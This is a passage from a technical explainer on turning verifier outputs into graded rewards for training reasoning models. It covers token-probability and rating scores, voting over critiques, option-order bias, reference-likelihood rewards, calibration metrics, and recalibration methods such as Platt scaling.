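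The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the trace, where the prompt tells the policy to put its answer. It therefore takes little compute to run on long traces, but it would accept the lucky perimeter calculation with full confidence, because its input doesn't include the area formula. Its training labels were the larger model's yes-or-no verdicts, so a score of 0.6 is best read as a 60% chance that the 72-billion-parameter model would accept the answer, rightly or wrongly.

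### Ratings and stated percentages

A verifier can also write its confidence as a number. Another prompt in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* has the verifier give a percentage, where 0% means a fatal flaw and anything from 51% to 99% means sound reasoning with some uncertainty. The values should be fine-grained, such as 87 or 23, so that the score reflects small differences between traces. This works with any model that can follow instructions, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable, and uses only a few extra tokens.

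What a confidence score measures depends on whether it comes before or after the reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026), which deals with models that rate their own answers, points out that a score given before the reasoning can depend only on the question, so it estimates how often the model solves such a problem. A score given after the answer can estimate whether that answer is right. A reward that has to separate several traces for the same problem therefore needs a score given after the trace.

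Stated ratings also lose information, because the model writes only one number even if several were likely. Suppose a verifier rates two traces from 1 to 9. For the first trace, it assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to ratings of 6, 7 and 8. For the second, it assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to ratings of 5, 7 and 8. The most likely rating is 7 for both traces, but the average ratings are 7.3 and 6.3, or 0.79 and 0.66 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

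*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four models as judges, on pairs of responses with known human preferences. The average was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. When judges rated responses separately on a nine-point scale, the most likely ratings tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those pairs, the average still picked the better response 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. On a 99-point scale, ties still made up 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B.

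Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, average over several criteria and repeated evaluations as well:

$$m_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi(v_g)\,p_{c,k}(v_g), \qquad s = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} m_{c,k}$$

There are C criteria, K evaluations of each criterion, and G possible ratings. In evaluation k of criterion c, rating v_g has probability p_{c,k}(v_g) and value φ(v_g). The average rating from that evaluation, calculated as in the example above, is m_{c,k}. The score s is the mean of these averages over all criteria and evaluations.

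Kwok and colleagues tested this on attempts by AI agents at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. An ordinary judge, which states one rating, gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons. With the probabilities of 20 rating tokens instead of one, successful attempts outscored failed ones 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. Evaluating 16 times instead of once raised this rate from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. These gains are modest, and Kwok and colleagues note that a finer scale only preserves information the verifier already has about an attempt, which rounding would otherwise discard.

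The judge in these tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which limits the scale to 20 ratings. The researchers used letters instead of digits for the ratings so that they could read a probability for each one.

### Voting among sampled critiques

A verifier that writes a critique before its verdict can do so several times, since random sampling makes each critique different. If v_k is 1 when critique k accepts the trace and 0 when it rejects it, the score is the share that accept:

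$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Eight critiques can give only nine values: 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1. The score is also noisy. If p is the share that would accept in an unlimited number of critiques, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

which is 0.17 for eight critiques and p = 0.6. For about one such trace in six, no more than three of the eight critiques will accept. Two equally convincing traces from the same group will typically get scores about 0.24 apart, and the policy will receive different advantages for them. This noise favours neither trace, so it averages out over many updates, but it makes each one less informative.

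Precision takes a lot of compute because the error falls only with the square root of K. The table is based on a batch of 256 traces and critiques of 400 tokens.

| Critiques per trace | Possible scores | Standard error at p = 0.6 | Tokens to write per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.1 million |
| 8 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.8 million |
| 32 | 33 | 0.09 | 3.3 million |
| 64 | 65 | 0.06 | 6.6 million |

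Before training, the small policy in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments generated about 840 tokens per solution to competition-style problems, or roughly 0.2 million for a batch of this size. Even with eight critiques, the verifier would generate almost four times as many tokens as the policy.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" after each of 32 critiques instead of counting verdicts. The score can then fall between multiples of 1/32, and it is slightly less noisy. In one of their examples, a solution contains a mistake in simplifying an equation. A scalar head scored it 0.827, while the average over critiques was 0.438. Both scores are too high for a wrong solution, but the average at least shows that the critiques were inconclusive.

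A vote measures how consistently a verifier reaches a verdict, not how likely that verdict is to be right. If the verifier overlooks the same missing condition in every critique, every vote will be to accept, and sampling more critiques won't help.

### Why reasoning pushes scores toward 0 and 1

Because critiques take so much compute to generate, a trainer might sample just one and read the probability of "Yes" at the end of it. That score is usually close to 0 or 1, because the critique already contains a judgment of whether the trace is right or wrong, and the verdict only has to match it.

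Suppose that 60% of a verifier's possible critiques find no error and end with a 0.99 probability of "Yes", and the other 40% find an error and end with 0.01. Averaged over all critiques, the probability is about 0.60:

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

But no single critique contains a number close to that. The uncertainty remains in whether a critique happens to find an error, and only repeated sampling reveals it.

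Wang and colleagues measured this effect by asking judges to rate responses with and without first writing a brief explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings for a response was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o had to name the better of two responses, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002. The spread shrank for every judge they measured. Qi and colleagues report that judges writing in a structured format can assign their verdict a probability above 0.999. For three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

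*Cherry-pick Override* ran into the same problem after it stopped using single letters. The judge wrote its reasoning first and then its verdict, so the verdict's probability reflected only what the judge had already written. A near-zero probability for another verdict was not evidence that the judge had never considered it.

A verifier can also give extreme scores without reasoning first. Su and colleagues' verifier gives its verdict in the first token, yet most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. Comparing a short answer with a reference is often easy, and a verifier that is right nearly every time should be confident.

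The critique is worth leaving out if it does little to improve the judgement. When Wang and colleagues used the average rating, judges that scored responses were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Leaving it out raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 72.7% to 79.3% when the model rated responses separately. But three of the four judges were general-purpose models, and all of them gave only one short explanation before each rating. In *Generative Verifiers*, verifiers that learned to check solutions step by step and voted over 32 critiques chose correct solutions more often than verifiers that answered "Yes" or "No" directly. Selecting solutions with such a verifier increased the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Careful critiques therefore seem worth having for mathematics, but a trainer who wants a graded score from them has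 to generate several per trace.

Qi and colleagues propose a method that takes less compute and recovers some of the uncertainty from a single critique. It uses a small fitted regression to combine signals from the checks the judge wrote down, including whether they agree with the final verdict. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the method gave a right verdict higher confidence than a wrong one 72% to 91% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

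### The order of the options

When a verifier chooses from a list, its probabilities depend partly on the position of each option. Suppose the right score for a trace is 0.60, but the verifier is biased against the first option. It might give "correct" a probability of 0.40 when that option is first and 0.77 when it is second. A trainer who rounds the score would reject the trace in the first case and accept it in the second.

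Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the effect of option order on a 27-billion-parameter judge, reading its probabilities for the option letters. Using only one order gave accuracy 5.4 percentage points lower on one benchmark and 8.8 points lower on another than averaging over both orders.

The effect of position bias depends on what the options are. If they are "correct" and "incorrect" in the same order every time, the bias shifts all the scores in a group of traces in the same direction. The ranking can stay the same, but the distances between scores change. If the options are two traces, the bias favours one over the other and can reverse their ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore show each pair in both orders, and Kwok and colleagues arrange a first round of comparisons so that every candidate appears once in each position.

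### A head that chooses among named options

Agnihotri and Kapoor get their own rewards from a decision head, which needs little compute, like a scalar head, but has the flexibility of a written question. Their company, FuturixAI, built a 26.1-billion-parameter judge from the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The judge receives the problem, the trace, an instruction, and up to 255 options, each with a name and a description. The head reads the last hidden state and returns a probability for every option in one pass, without writing any text. Since the options are the only possible outputs, no probability is lost to punctuation or alternative spellings.

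For an outcome reward, the instruction is "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" The two options are that the answer is correct, or that it is wrong, missing or not stated. To find mistakes, the researchers split the trace into at most 30 steps and ask for the earliest one that contains an error. The options are the individual steps, plus one for no error. The company trained the head for decisions in general, not on reward-model data or labelled reasoning steps.

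This head was much less sensitive to order, losing at most 0.8 points when the researchers used only one order. On sampled answers from a public benchmark, it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the original Qwen model read through its option letters. A new head trained on the original model's hidden states closed only about half of the gap in squared error, so the decision training must have changed the underlying model as well as the head.

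In their main experiment, a separate graphics processor scored 256 answers, each in two option orders, in 146 seconds of a 340-second training step. They estimate that a judge writing 8 to 32 critiques per answer would have to generate 10 to 100 times more text. Like a scalar head, the faster judge has to assess the whole trace without writing down any checks. It also accepts at most 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the trace length that DeepSeek allowed at the start of its R1-Zero run.

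### The policy's own probability of the reference answer

A trainer who has reference answers can also do without a verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree, in which the policy writes its reasoning z for a problem x, and the trainer puts the reference answer y* where the policy's own answer would go. One more pass through the policy gives the probability that it would have written that answer:

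$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If only one string counts as correct, the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after its reasoning equals the average binary reward for that reasoning. Suppose the reference answer is 18, and the policy would answer 18 in 70% of cases and 16 in the rest. Sampling an answer gives a reward of 1 or 0, while VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never increases the variance of the update and leaves its average unchanged. The same probability also sets how strongly the update trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, so poor reasoning that leads to a different answer has little effect.

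The equality fails if the answer can be written in several ways. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy nearly always writes 1.6, good reasoning gets a reward close to zero. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the training data, results on mathematics improved slightly. The method is also sensitive to how text splits into tokens, because the last character before the answer can merge with the text after it into a single token. The researchers had to cut the trace one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer, and training was unstable when they didn't.

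Long answers are a bigger problem, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With an average of 0.9 per token, a 100-token reference answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Raising the average to 0.95 increases that to only 0.006, so a clear improvement in the reasoning barely changes the reward. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers shorter than seven tokens.

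Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average of the token probabilities instead of the product:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} p_t$$

where |y*| is the number of tokens in the reference and p_t is the probability of token t given everything before it. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.006 and the average is 0.54. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold but the average only reaches 0.55.

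This makes the reward more stable, but it is no longer the probability of any event. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer are easy to guess and the policy gets the decisive one wrong, the average can still be about 0.9. RLPR partly corrects for this by computing the same average without any reasoning, calling it r′, and rewarding only the improvement:

$$\hat{r} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\big)$$

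Reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely gets a score of 0. To test the average before this correction, Yu, Ji and colleagues had people label eight answers to each of 100 questions. The average ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained for the task, by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions.

The score can also be the logarithm of the product. For the 100-token reference, this gives −10.5 at 0.9 per token and −5.1 at 0.95, so the improvement is easy to see. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) found this to be the only version that worked on both short and long answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also describes it as more practical than the plain probability for long references. The logarithm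 has no lower limit, however, so it isn't a soft reward between 0 and 1.

These numbers measure something different from a verifier's confidence, even when they fall in the same range. A verifier judges the answer that the policy wrote, while VeriFree and RLPR discard that answer and measure how strongly the reasoning leads the policy to the reference. In the slipped perimeter trace, the reasoning correctly reaches 18 but the final answer is 16, so a verifier that checks the final answer should score the trace near 0. VeriFree would delete the 16 and probably give the trace a reward close to 1, since 18 is the natural continuation. A fixed verifier also gives the same trace the same score throughout training, but the policy's probability of the reference can rise simply because training has made the policy more likely to write answers in that form.

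## Testing whether the scores are calibrated

A verifier may give a trace the same score every time, but that score can still be wrong. Trainers can check for this by comparing the verifier's scores with the correct verdicts on traces already known to be right or wrong, ideally before using the verifier as a reward.

### Collecting traces and drawing a reliability curve

The test traces should resemble the ones the verifier will reward, because calibration depends on the traces as well as on the verifier. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with a small example. A verifier scores half of a collection at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and these scores match the success rates exactly. A second collection has the same mix of scores and the same overall accuracy of 50%, but traces scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and traces scored 0.75 are right 25% of the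 time. The average gap between score and success rate is therefore 0 in the first collection and 0.5 in the second, and detecting this difference would require new labels.

Each trace needs a label for the event that the score is supposed to predict. If the labels come from an answer key, any mistakes in the key will look like mistakes by the verifier.

A trainer who uses some of the labels to adjust the scores should split the data by question, so that all traces for one question stay on the same side of the split. Traces for the same question share its difficulty and often contain the same mistake, so splitting them at random would leak information about the test questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor randomly split the questions in half 20 times and average the results.

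The next step is to sort the test traces into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. The reliability curve plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct traces on the vertical axis. A calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

Suppose that a verifier scores 100 traces and uses only two values:

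| Score | Traces | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both points lie below the diagonal. With 50 traces in a bin, the standard error of the share of correct traces is about 0.06, so the gap at 0.9 is almost certainly real, but the gap at 0.3 could be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger if many of the traces answer the same few questions.

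### Four summary numbers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of traces in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|$$

Here n is the total number of traces, n_b is the number in bin b, s̄_b is their average score and ȳ_b is the share of them that are correct. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

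The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score s_i and its label y_i, which is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

At a score of 0.9, each of the 35 correct traces adds 0.01 and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.3, the 10 correct traces add 0.49 each and the 40 wrong ones add 0.09 each. The total is 21 over 100 traces, so the Brier score is 0.21.

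Squaring the error matters because absolute error would favour exaggerated scores. If a trace has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a score of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a score of 1. The expected squared error is lowest for a score of 0.7. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule, the statistical term for a measure on which the honest probability has the best expected result.

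Log loss is another proper scoring rule:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\big]$$

It comes to 0.65 in the example. Log loss penalizes near-certain wrong scores much more than the Brier score does. Raising a wrong trace's score from 0.9 to 0.999 increases its squared error only from 0.81 to almost 1, but triples its log loss from 2.3 to 6.9. A wrong trace with a score of exactly 1 would make the log loss infinite, so Afrin and Shihab keep all scores at least one millionth away from 0 and 1.

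AUROC measures how well the scores rank correct traces above wrong ones. Pairing each of the 45 correct traces with each of the 55 wrong ones gives 2,475 pairs. The correct trace has the higher score in 1,400 pairs, the same score in 925 and the lower score in 150. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, squaring every score would leave it unchanged but move the reliability curve.

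### Why ECE cannot choose a verifier

Since 45 of the 100 traces are correct, a program that gives every trace a score of 0.45 has no calibration error at all.

| Measure | Verifier | Constant 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.2475 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

ECE prefers the constant, which would be useless as a reward because every advantage would be zero. The other three measures prefer the verifier. A decomposition of the Brier score shows why:

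$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{s}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

where ȳ is the overall share correct. It is exact when all traces in a bin have the same score. The first term, reliability, is the squared version of the calibration gap. The second, resolution, measures how far the bins' success rates lie from the overall rate. The last depends only on the traces. For the verifier, the sum is 0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.21. The constant has zero for both reliability and resolution. Refitting the scores can remove the 0.025, but only a verifier that separates right from wrong better can increase the resolution.

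In practice, confidence signals with similar ECEs can differ in resolution or Brier score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. The signal based on agreement between a model's answers had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence, although the signals didn't all cover the same questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor refitted their judge and an ordinary reading of its base model on the same 100 labels. The ECEs were 0.058 for the judge and 0.059 for the base model, but the judge's Brier score was clearly better, at 0.184 compared with 0.222 (lower is better).

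ECE also depends on the bins and the number of traces. A perfectly calibrated verifier whose scores are spread evenly over ten bins would, by chance, have an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 traces and 0.03 on 1,000. Wide bins can make ECE too low, because scores that are too high can cancel scores that are too low. Comparing the average score with overall accuracy is a useful check, since Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between them. In the example, the average score is 0.60 and overall accuracy is 0.45. The difference of 0.15 equals the ECE because both gaps are in the same direction.

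### Ranking traces for the same prompt

All four measures pool traces from different prompts, whereas GRPO compares traces for the same prompt. Suppose the 50 traces scored 0.9 all answer easy problems, and the 50 scored 0.3 all answer hard ones. The scores within each group are then identical, so the policy learns nothing, even though the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe a more extreme example. A model solves easy questions 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and its confidence score is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. With equal numbers of each kind of question, calibration is perfect and the pooled AUROC is 0.95. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so the score can't distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones.

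They therefore measure within-question discrimination, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, counting only pairs of answers to the same question:

$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q w_q}{\sum_q n_q^{+}\,n_q^{-}}$$

Question q has n_q⁺ right answers and n_q⁻ wrong ones, and w_q is the number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Questions with only right or only wrong answers form no pairs, so they don't count. Evenly split questions count most, because 15 right and 15 wrong answers make 225 pairs, while one right and 29 wrong make 29. A trainer who cares about hard prompts could average over questions instead.

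Taubenfeld and colleagues had nine models rate their own answers to questions from four benchmarks, with 30 answers per question, and used the ratings as weights in a vote. Having the model state 0 or 1 gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) after a one-parameter refit, 0.005, but rated the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of pairs of answers to the same question. A weighted vote over ten answers used 10% fewer samples than an ordinary vote needed for the same accuracy. Reading the probability of the token "1" instead gave a higher ECE, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly and used 46% fewer samples. Voting differs from training, but both depend on comparing answers to the same question.

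A score can rank traces well within each prompt and still be badly calibrated. Subtracting the average score of a prompt's traces removes any error they all share, but not errors in the differences between their scores. Calibration across all prompts matters more if the trainer compares scores from different prompts, for example by keeping only traces that score above a fixed threshold.

Ranking traces for the same hard problem can be difficult. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plots average scores for 32 traces on each of three AIME problems. With earlier process reward models, the curves for correct and incorrect traces often overlapped substantially. Three problems only illustrate this failure, but a benchmark average would hide it.

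Some papers call a verifier "calibrated" when it separates right answers from wrong ones well. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to rate pairs of solutions from 0 to 10. At first it gave almost everything a high score, but after training its ratings for right and wrong answers were much more distinct. This is evidence that the verifier ranks answers better, but not that it is calibrated. Their reward squeezes the rating into the range from 0.1 to 0.9 before computing log loss, so the best rating for an answer with a 90% chance of being right is 10 out of 10. Dividing the ratings by ten to get probabilities would therefore exaggerate the verifier's confidence, even after ideal training.

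### Measurements on fixed data

Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company makes the judge, tested it on 1,024 answers from other models in each of five domains: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), following precise instructions (IFEval), graduate-level science (GPQA) and short Python programs (MBPP+). The table gives results before any refitting. "Option letters" refers to the base model, with scores taken from the probabilities it gives to the answer letters.

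| Domain | Answers correct | ECE, decision head | ECE, option letters | Accuracy when the head scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 0.084 | 0.133 | 87% of 128 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 0.096 | 0.094 | 94% of 224 |
| IFEval | 50% | 0.086 | 0.199 | 91% of 197 |
| GPQA | 39% | 0.118 | 0.100 | 76% of 49 |
| MBPP+ | 60% | 0.162 | 0.211 | 74% of 487 |

The decision head was clearly better calibrated in three domains and slightly worse in the other two. Its high scores were close to accurate except on science and code. The problem is more serious on code because the judge scored nearly half of all programs above 0.9, and about a quarter of those were wrong. These high-scoring programs account for almost half of the ECE on code.

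The preference-trained reward model in the same study was much further off. Its sigmoid scores averaged 0.90, while the true rate was 0.47. Its ECE was 0.455, nearly all of it because the scores were too high overall. It ranked answers about as well as the option letters did.

Process reward models also tend to score too high. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had six policies write solutions to problems from MATH500, a 500-problem sample from MATH, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. After each step, they estimated the policy's chance of success by sampling continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. They compared these estimates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model.

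| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates made up 97% of the squared error. Park and colleagues conclude that the problem is worse for weaker policies and harder problems. Harder problems raised the error for five of the six policies. The claim about weaker policies fits the MATH500 results, but on AIME the weakest policy had the smallest error and the strongest had the largest. Perhaps the stronger policies' failed attempts looked more convincing.

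Part of this error occurs because the reward model was trained on labels for whether each step is correct, while the test measured whether the policy would reach a correct answer.

The mistake is costly if a trainer takes the score literally. For a chance p of success per attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up, which is 13 for p = 0.3. Park and colleagues used the verifier's score for the bare question as p, with a limit of 64 attempts. On MATH500, the scores were so high that the method averaged barely more than one attempt per question. Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the problems this way, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts and the verifier picked the best.

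General-purpose judges that give their confidence as a number can do even worse. Afrin and Shihab tested eight small models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on answers from eight domains. Their ECE averaged 0.39 and their AUROC 0.61. Each test had only 24 answers, which inflates ECE, but their average Brier score was also poor, at 0.41, when always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Stronger judges gave better probabilities. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged a Brier score of 0.30, and only the strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than always answering 0.5, with a score of 0.23.

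Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise found that judges' confidence considerably overstated their accuracy. Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models for their confidence in their own answers and found that, on questions nobody could know the answer to, they tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the mathematics questions, but five had a worse overall Brier score than the benchmark's baseline for calibrated guessing.

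Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, compared models' stated confidence with a score from outside the model. Their program extracts claims such as molecular formulas from an answer and checks them against databases. The trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. It measures a degree of quality, but a trainer can still test how well it predicts whether an answer is correct. On 958 answers with both scores, the ECE was 0.093 for the trust score and 0.139 for stated confidence. Stated confidence averaged 0.87 and accuracy was 83%. Because that difference of 0.04 is smaller than the ECE, stated confidence must have been too high in some ranges and too low in others. The trust score's lower ECE doesn't establish that it separates right answers from wrong ones better.

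### Why difficulty and missing knowledge raise scores

Scores can be too high on hard problems even if the verifier is just as good at telling right from wrong there. Suppose that it approves 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones. Where 60% of traces are correct, an approved trace is right 87% of the time:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.87$$

Where only 10% of traces are correct, the same calculation gives 33%. Unless it adjusts for difficulty, a verifier that learned to score approved traces at 0.87 on ordinary problems will therefore score them far too high on hard problems and too low on very easy ones.

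This doesn't explain the results on code, where the decision head had its highest ECE even though 60% of the programs were correct, the largest share of any domain. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the high ECE to missing knowledge, which can keep a verifier from detecting a mistake and lowering its score. Their judge reads a program without running it, so it can miss an unusual input that makes a hidden test fail. They suggest that some of the graduate-level science questions also require knowledge that a 27-billion-parameter model lacks.

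Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured how often pairs of models, drawn from a set of 18, failed the same biology and psychology questions, beyond what the questions' difficulty would predict. Three of the models then judged answers to law and business questions. The more a judge shared another model's failures, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.51). The correlation was 0.44 on mathematics problems. This is consistent with shared gaps in knowledge causing the judges' errors, but doesn't prove it.

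Using the policy's own base model as the verifier could therefore be risky. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when the user had supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the models' own.

High confidence also doesn't show that the verifier has the facts it needs. Qi and colleagues found that 95% of a judge's errors on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, had token probabilities above 0.999. In 59% of the errors, the judge's written checks largely agreed with its wrong verdict, so looking for contradictions in its reasoning wouldn't have exposed them. In the chemistry study, the models' error rate on molecular formulas rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for recent ones. A database can supply those formulas, but asking the model to think again usually won't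 produce them.

A trainer should draw separate reliability curves for problems the policy often solves and problems it rarely solves. Suppose a bin of traces scored 0.6 contains equal numbers from easy problems, where 80% are correct, and hard problems, where 40% are. The bin is 60% correct, so it looks calibrated, but its scores are 0.2 too low on the easy problems and 0.2 too high on the hard ones.

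## Correcting miscalibrated scores

A trainer can often close much of the gap between a verifier's scores and the true success rates without changing the verifier. One correction needs no labels, and another needs about a hundred. Training the verifier, or a new part of it, takes far more resources, but it can also make the verifier better at distinguishing right traces from wrong ones, which a correction fitted to its scores can't do.

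### Averaging over option orders

If the verifier chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", the trainer can ask twice with the options swapped and average the two probabilities of "correct". The biased verifier described earlier gave a trace 0.40 in one order and 0.77 in the other. The average is 0.585, close to the right score of 0.60.

Agnihotri and Kapoor score the options in both orders before making any other correction. This doubles the number of passes through the judge, and they note that a single order would save time. Using one order might be reasonable for their decision head, which loses less than a point of accuracy, but not for a judge whose scores are read from its option letters. For a long list of options, such as the steps of a solution, they use only the forward and reversed orders. These two orders can't remove every position bias, because an option in the middle of the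 list stays there.

### Fitting a curve to labelled traces

A verifier that is overconfident in both orders is still overconfident after averaging. The next repair is a function that turns raw scores into corrected ones. The trainer fits it on labelled traces and then freezes it. The usual formulas work with log-odds:

$$\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The log-odds are 0 for a score of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. The sigmoid σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

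Temperature scaling has one parameter, T:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

Temperature scaling with T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, which helps when a verifier's high scores are too high and its low scores are too low. It can't correct scores that are too high across the whole range, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged and raises lower scores.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

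$$s' = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\big)$$

Here a has the same role as 1/T, and b moves all the scores in the same direction. A shift is the right correction when the verifier is sound but was trained on a different mix of correct and wrong traces. The verifier in the last section, which approved 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones, should score an approved trace at 0.87 when 60% of traces are correct and at 0.33 when 10% are. Adding −2.60 to the log-odds changes 0.87 to 0.33, and the same shift corrects the scores of rejected traces.

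Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It finds the rising staircase g that lies closest to the labels:

$$\min_g \sum_i \big(g(s_i) - y_i\big)^2 \quad \text{with } g(s) \le g(t) \text{ whenever } s \le t$$

If four equal groups of traces, ordered from lowest to highest score, have success rates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, isotonic regression merges the middle two and gives both 0.45. It suits a verifier with an oddly shaped reliability curve and a trainer with plenty of labels, because it estimates each calibrated score only from the traces that receive it. When these scores are used as rewards, traces in the same group get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if this happens to all the traces sampled for it. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin, has this problem too, and can also reverse the order of two bins by chance.

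### A worked case

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers to MATH problems, written by four models other than their policy. For their decision head, they got a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. For the ordinary judge, which is the base model read through its option letters, they got a = 0.718 and b = −0.799. A raw score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.197, so the corrected scores are

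$$\sigma(1.036 \times 2.197 - 0.556) = \sigma(1.720) = 0.85$$

$$\sigma(0.718 \times 2.197 - 0.799) = \sigma(0.779) = 0.69$$

The same constants give these results for other scores:

| Raw score | Corrected, decision head | Corrected, option letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

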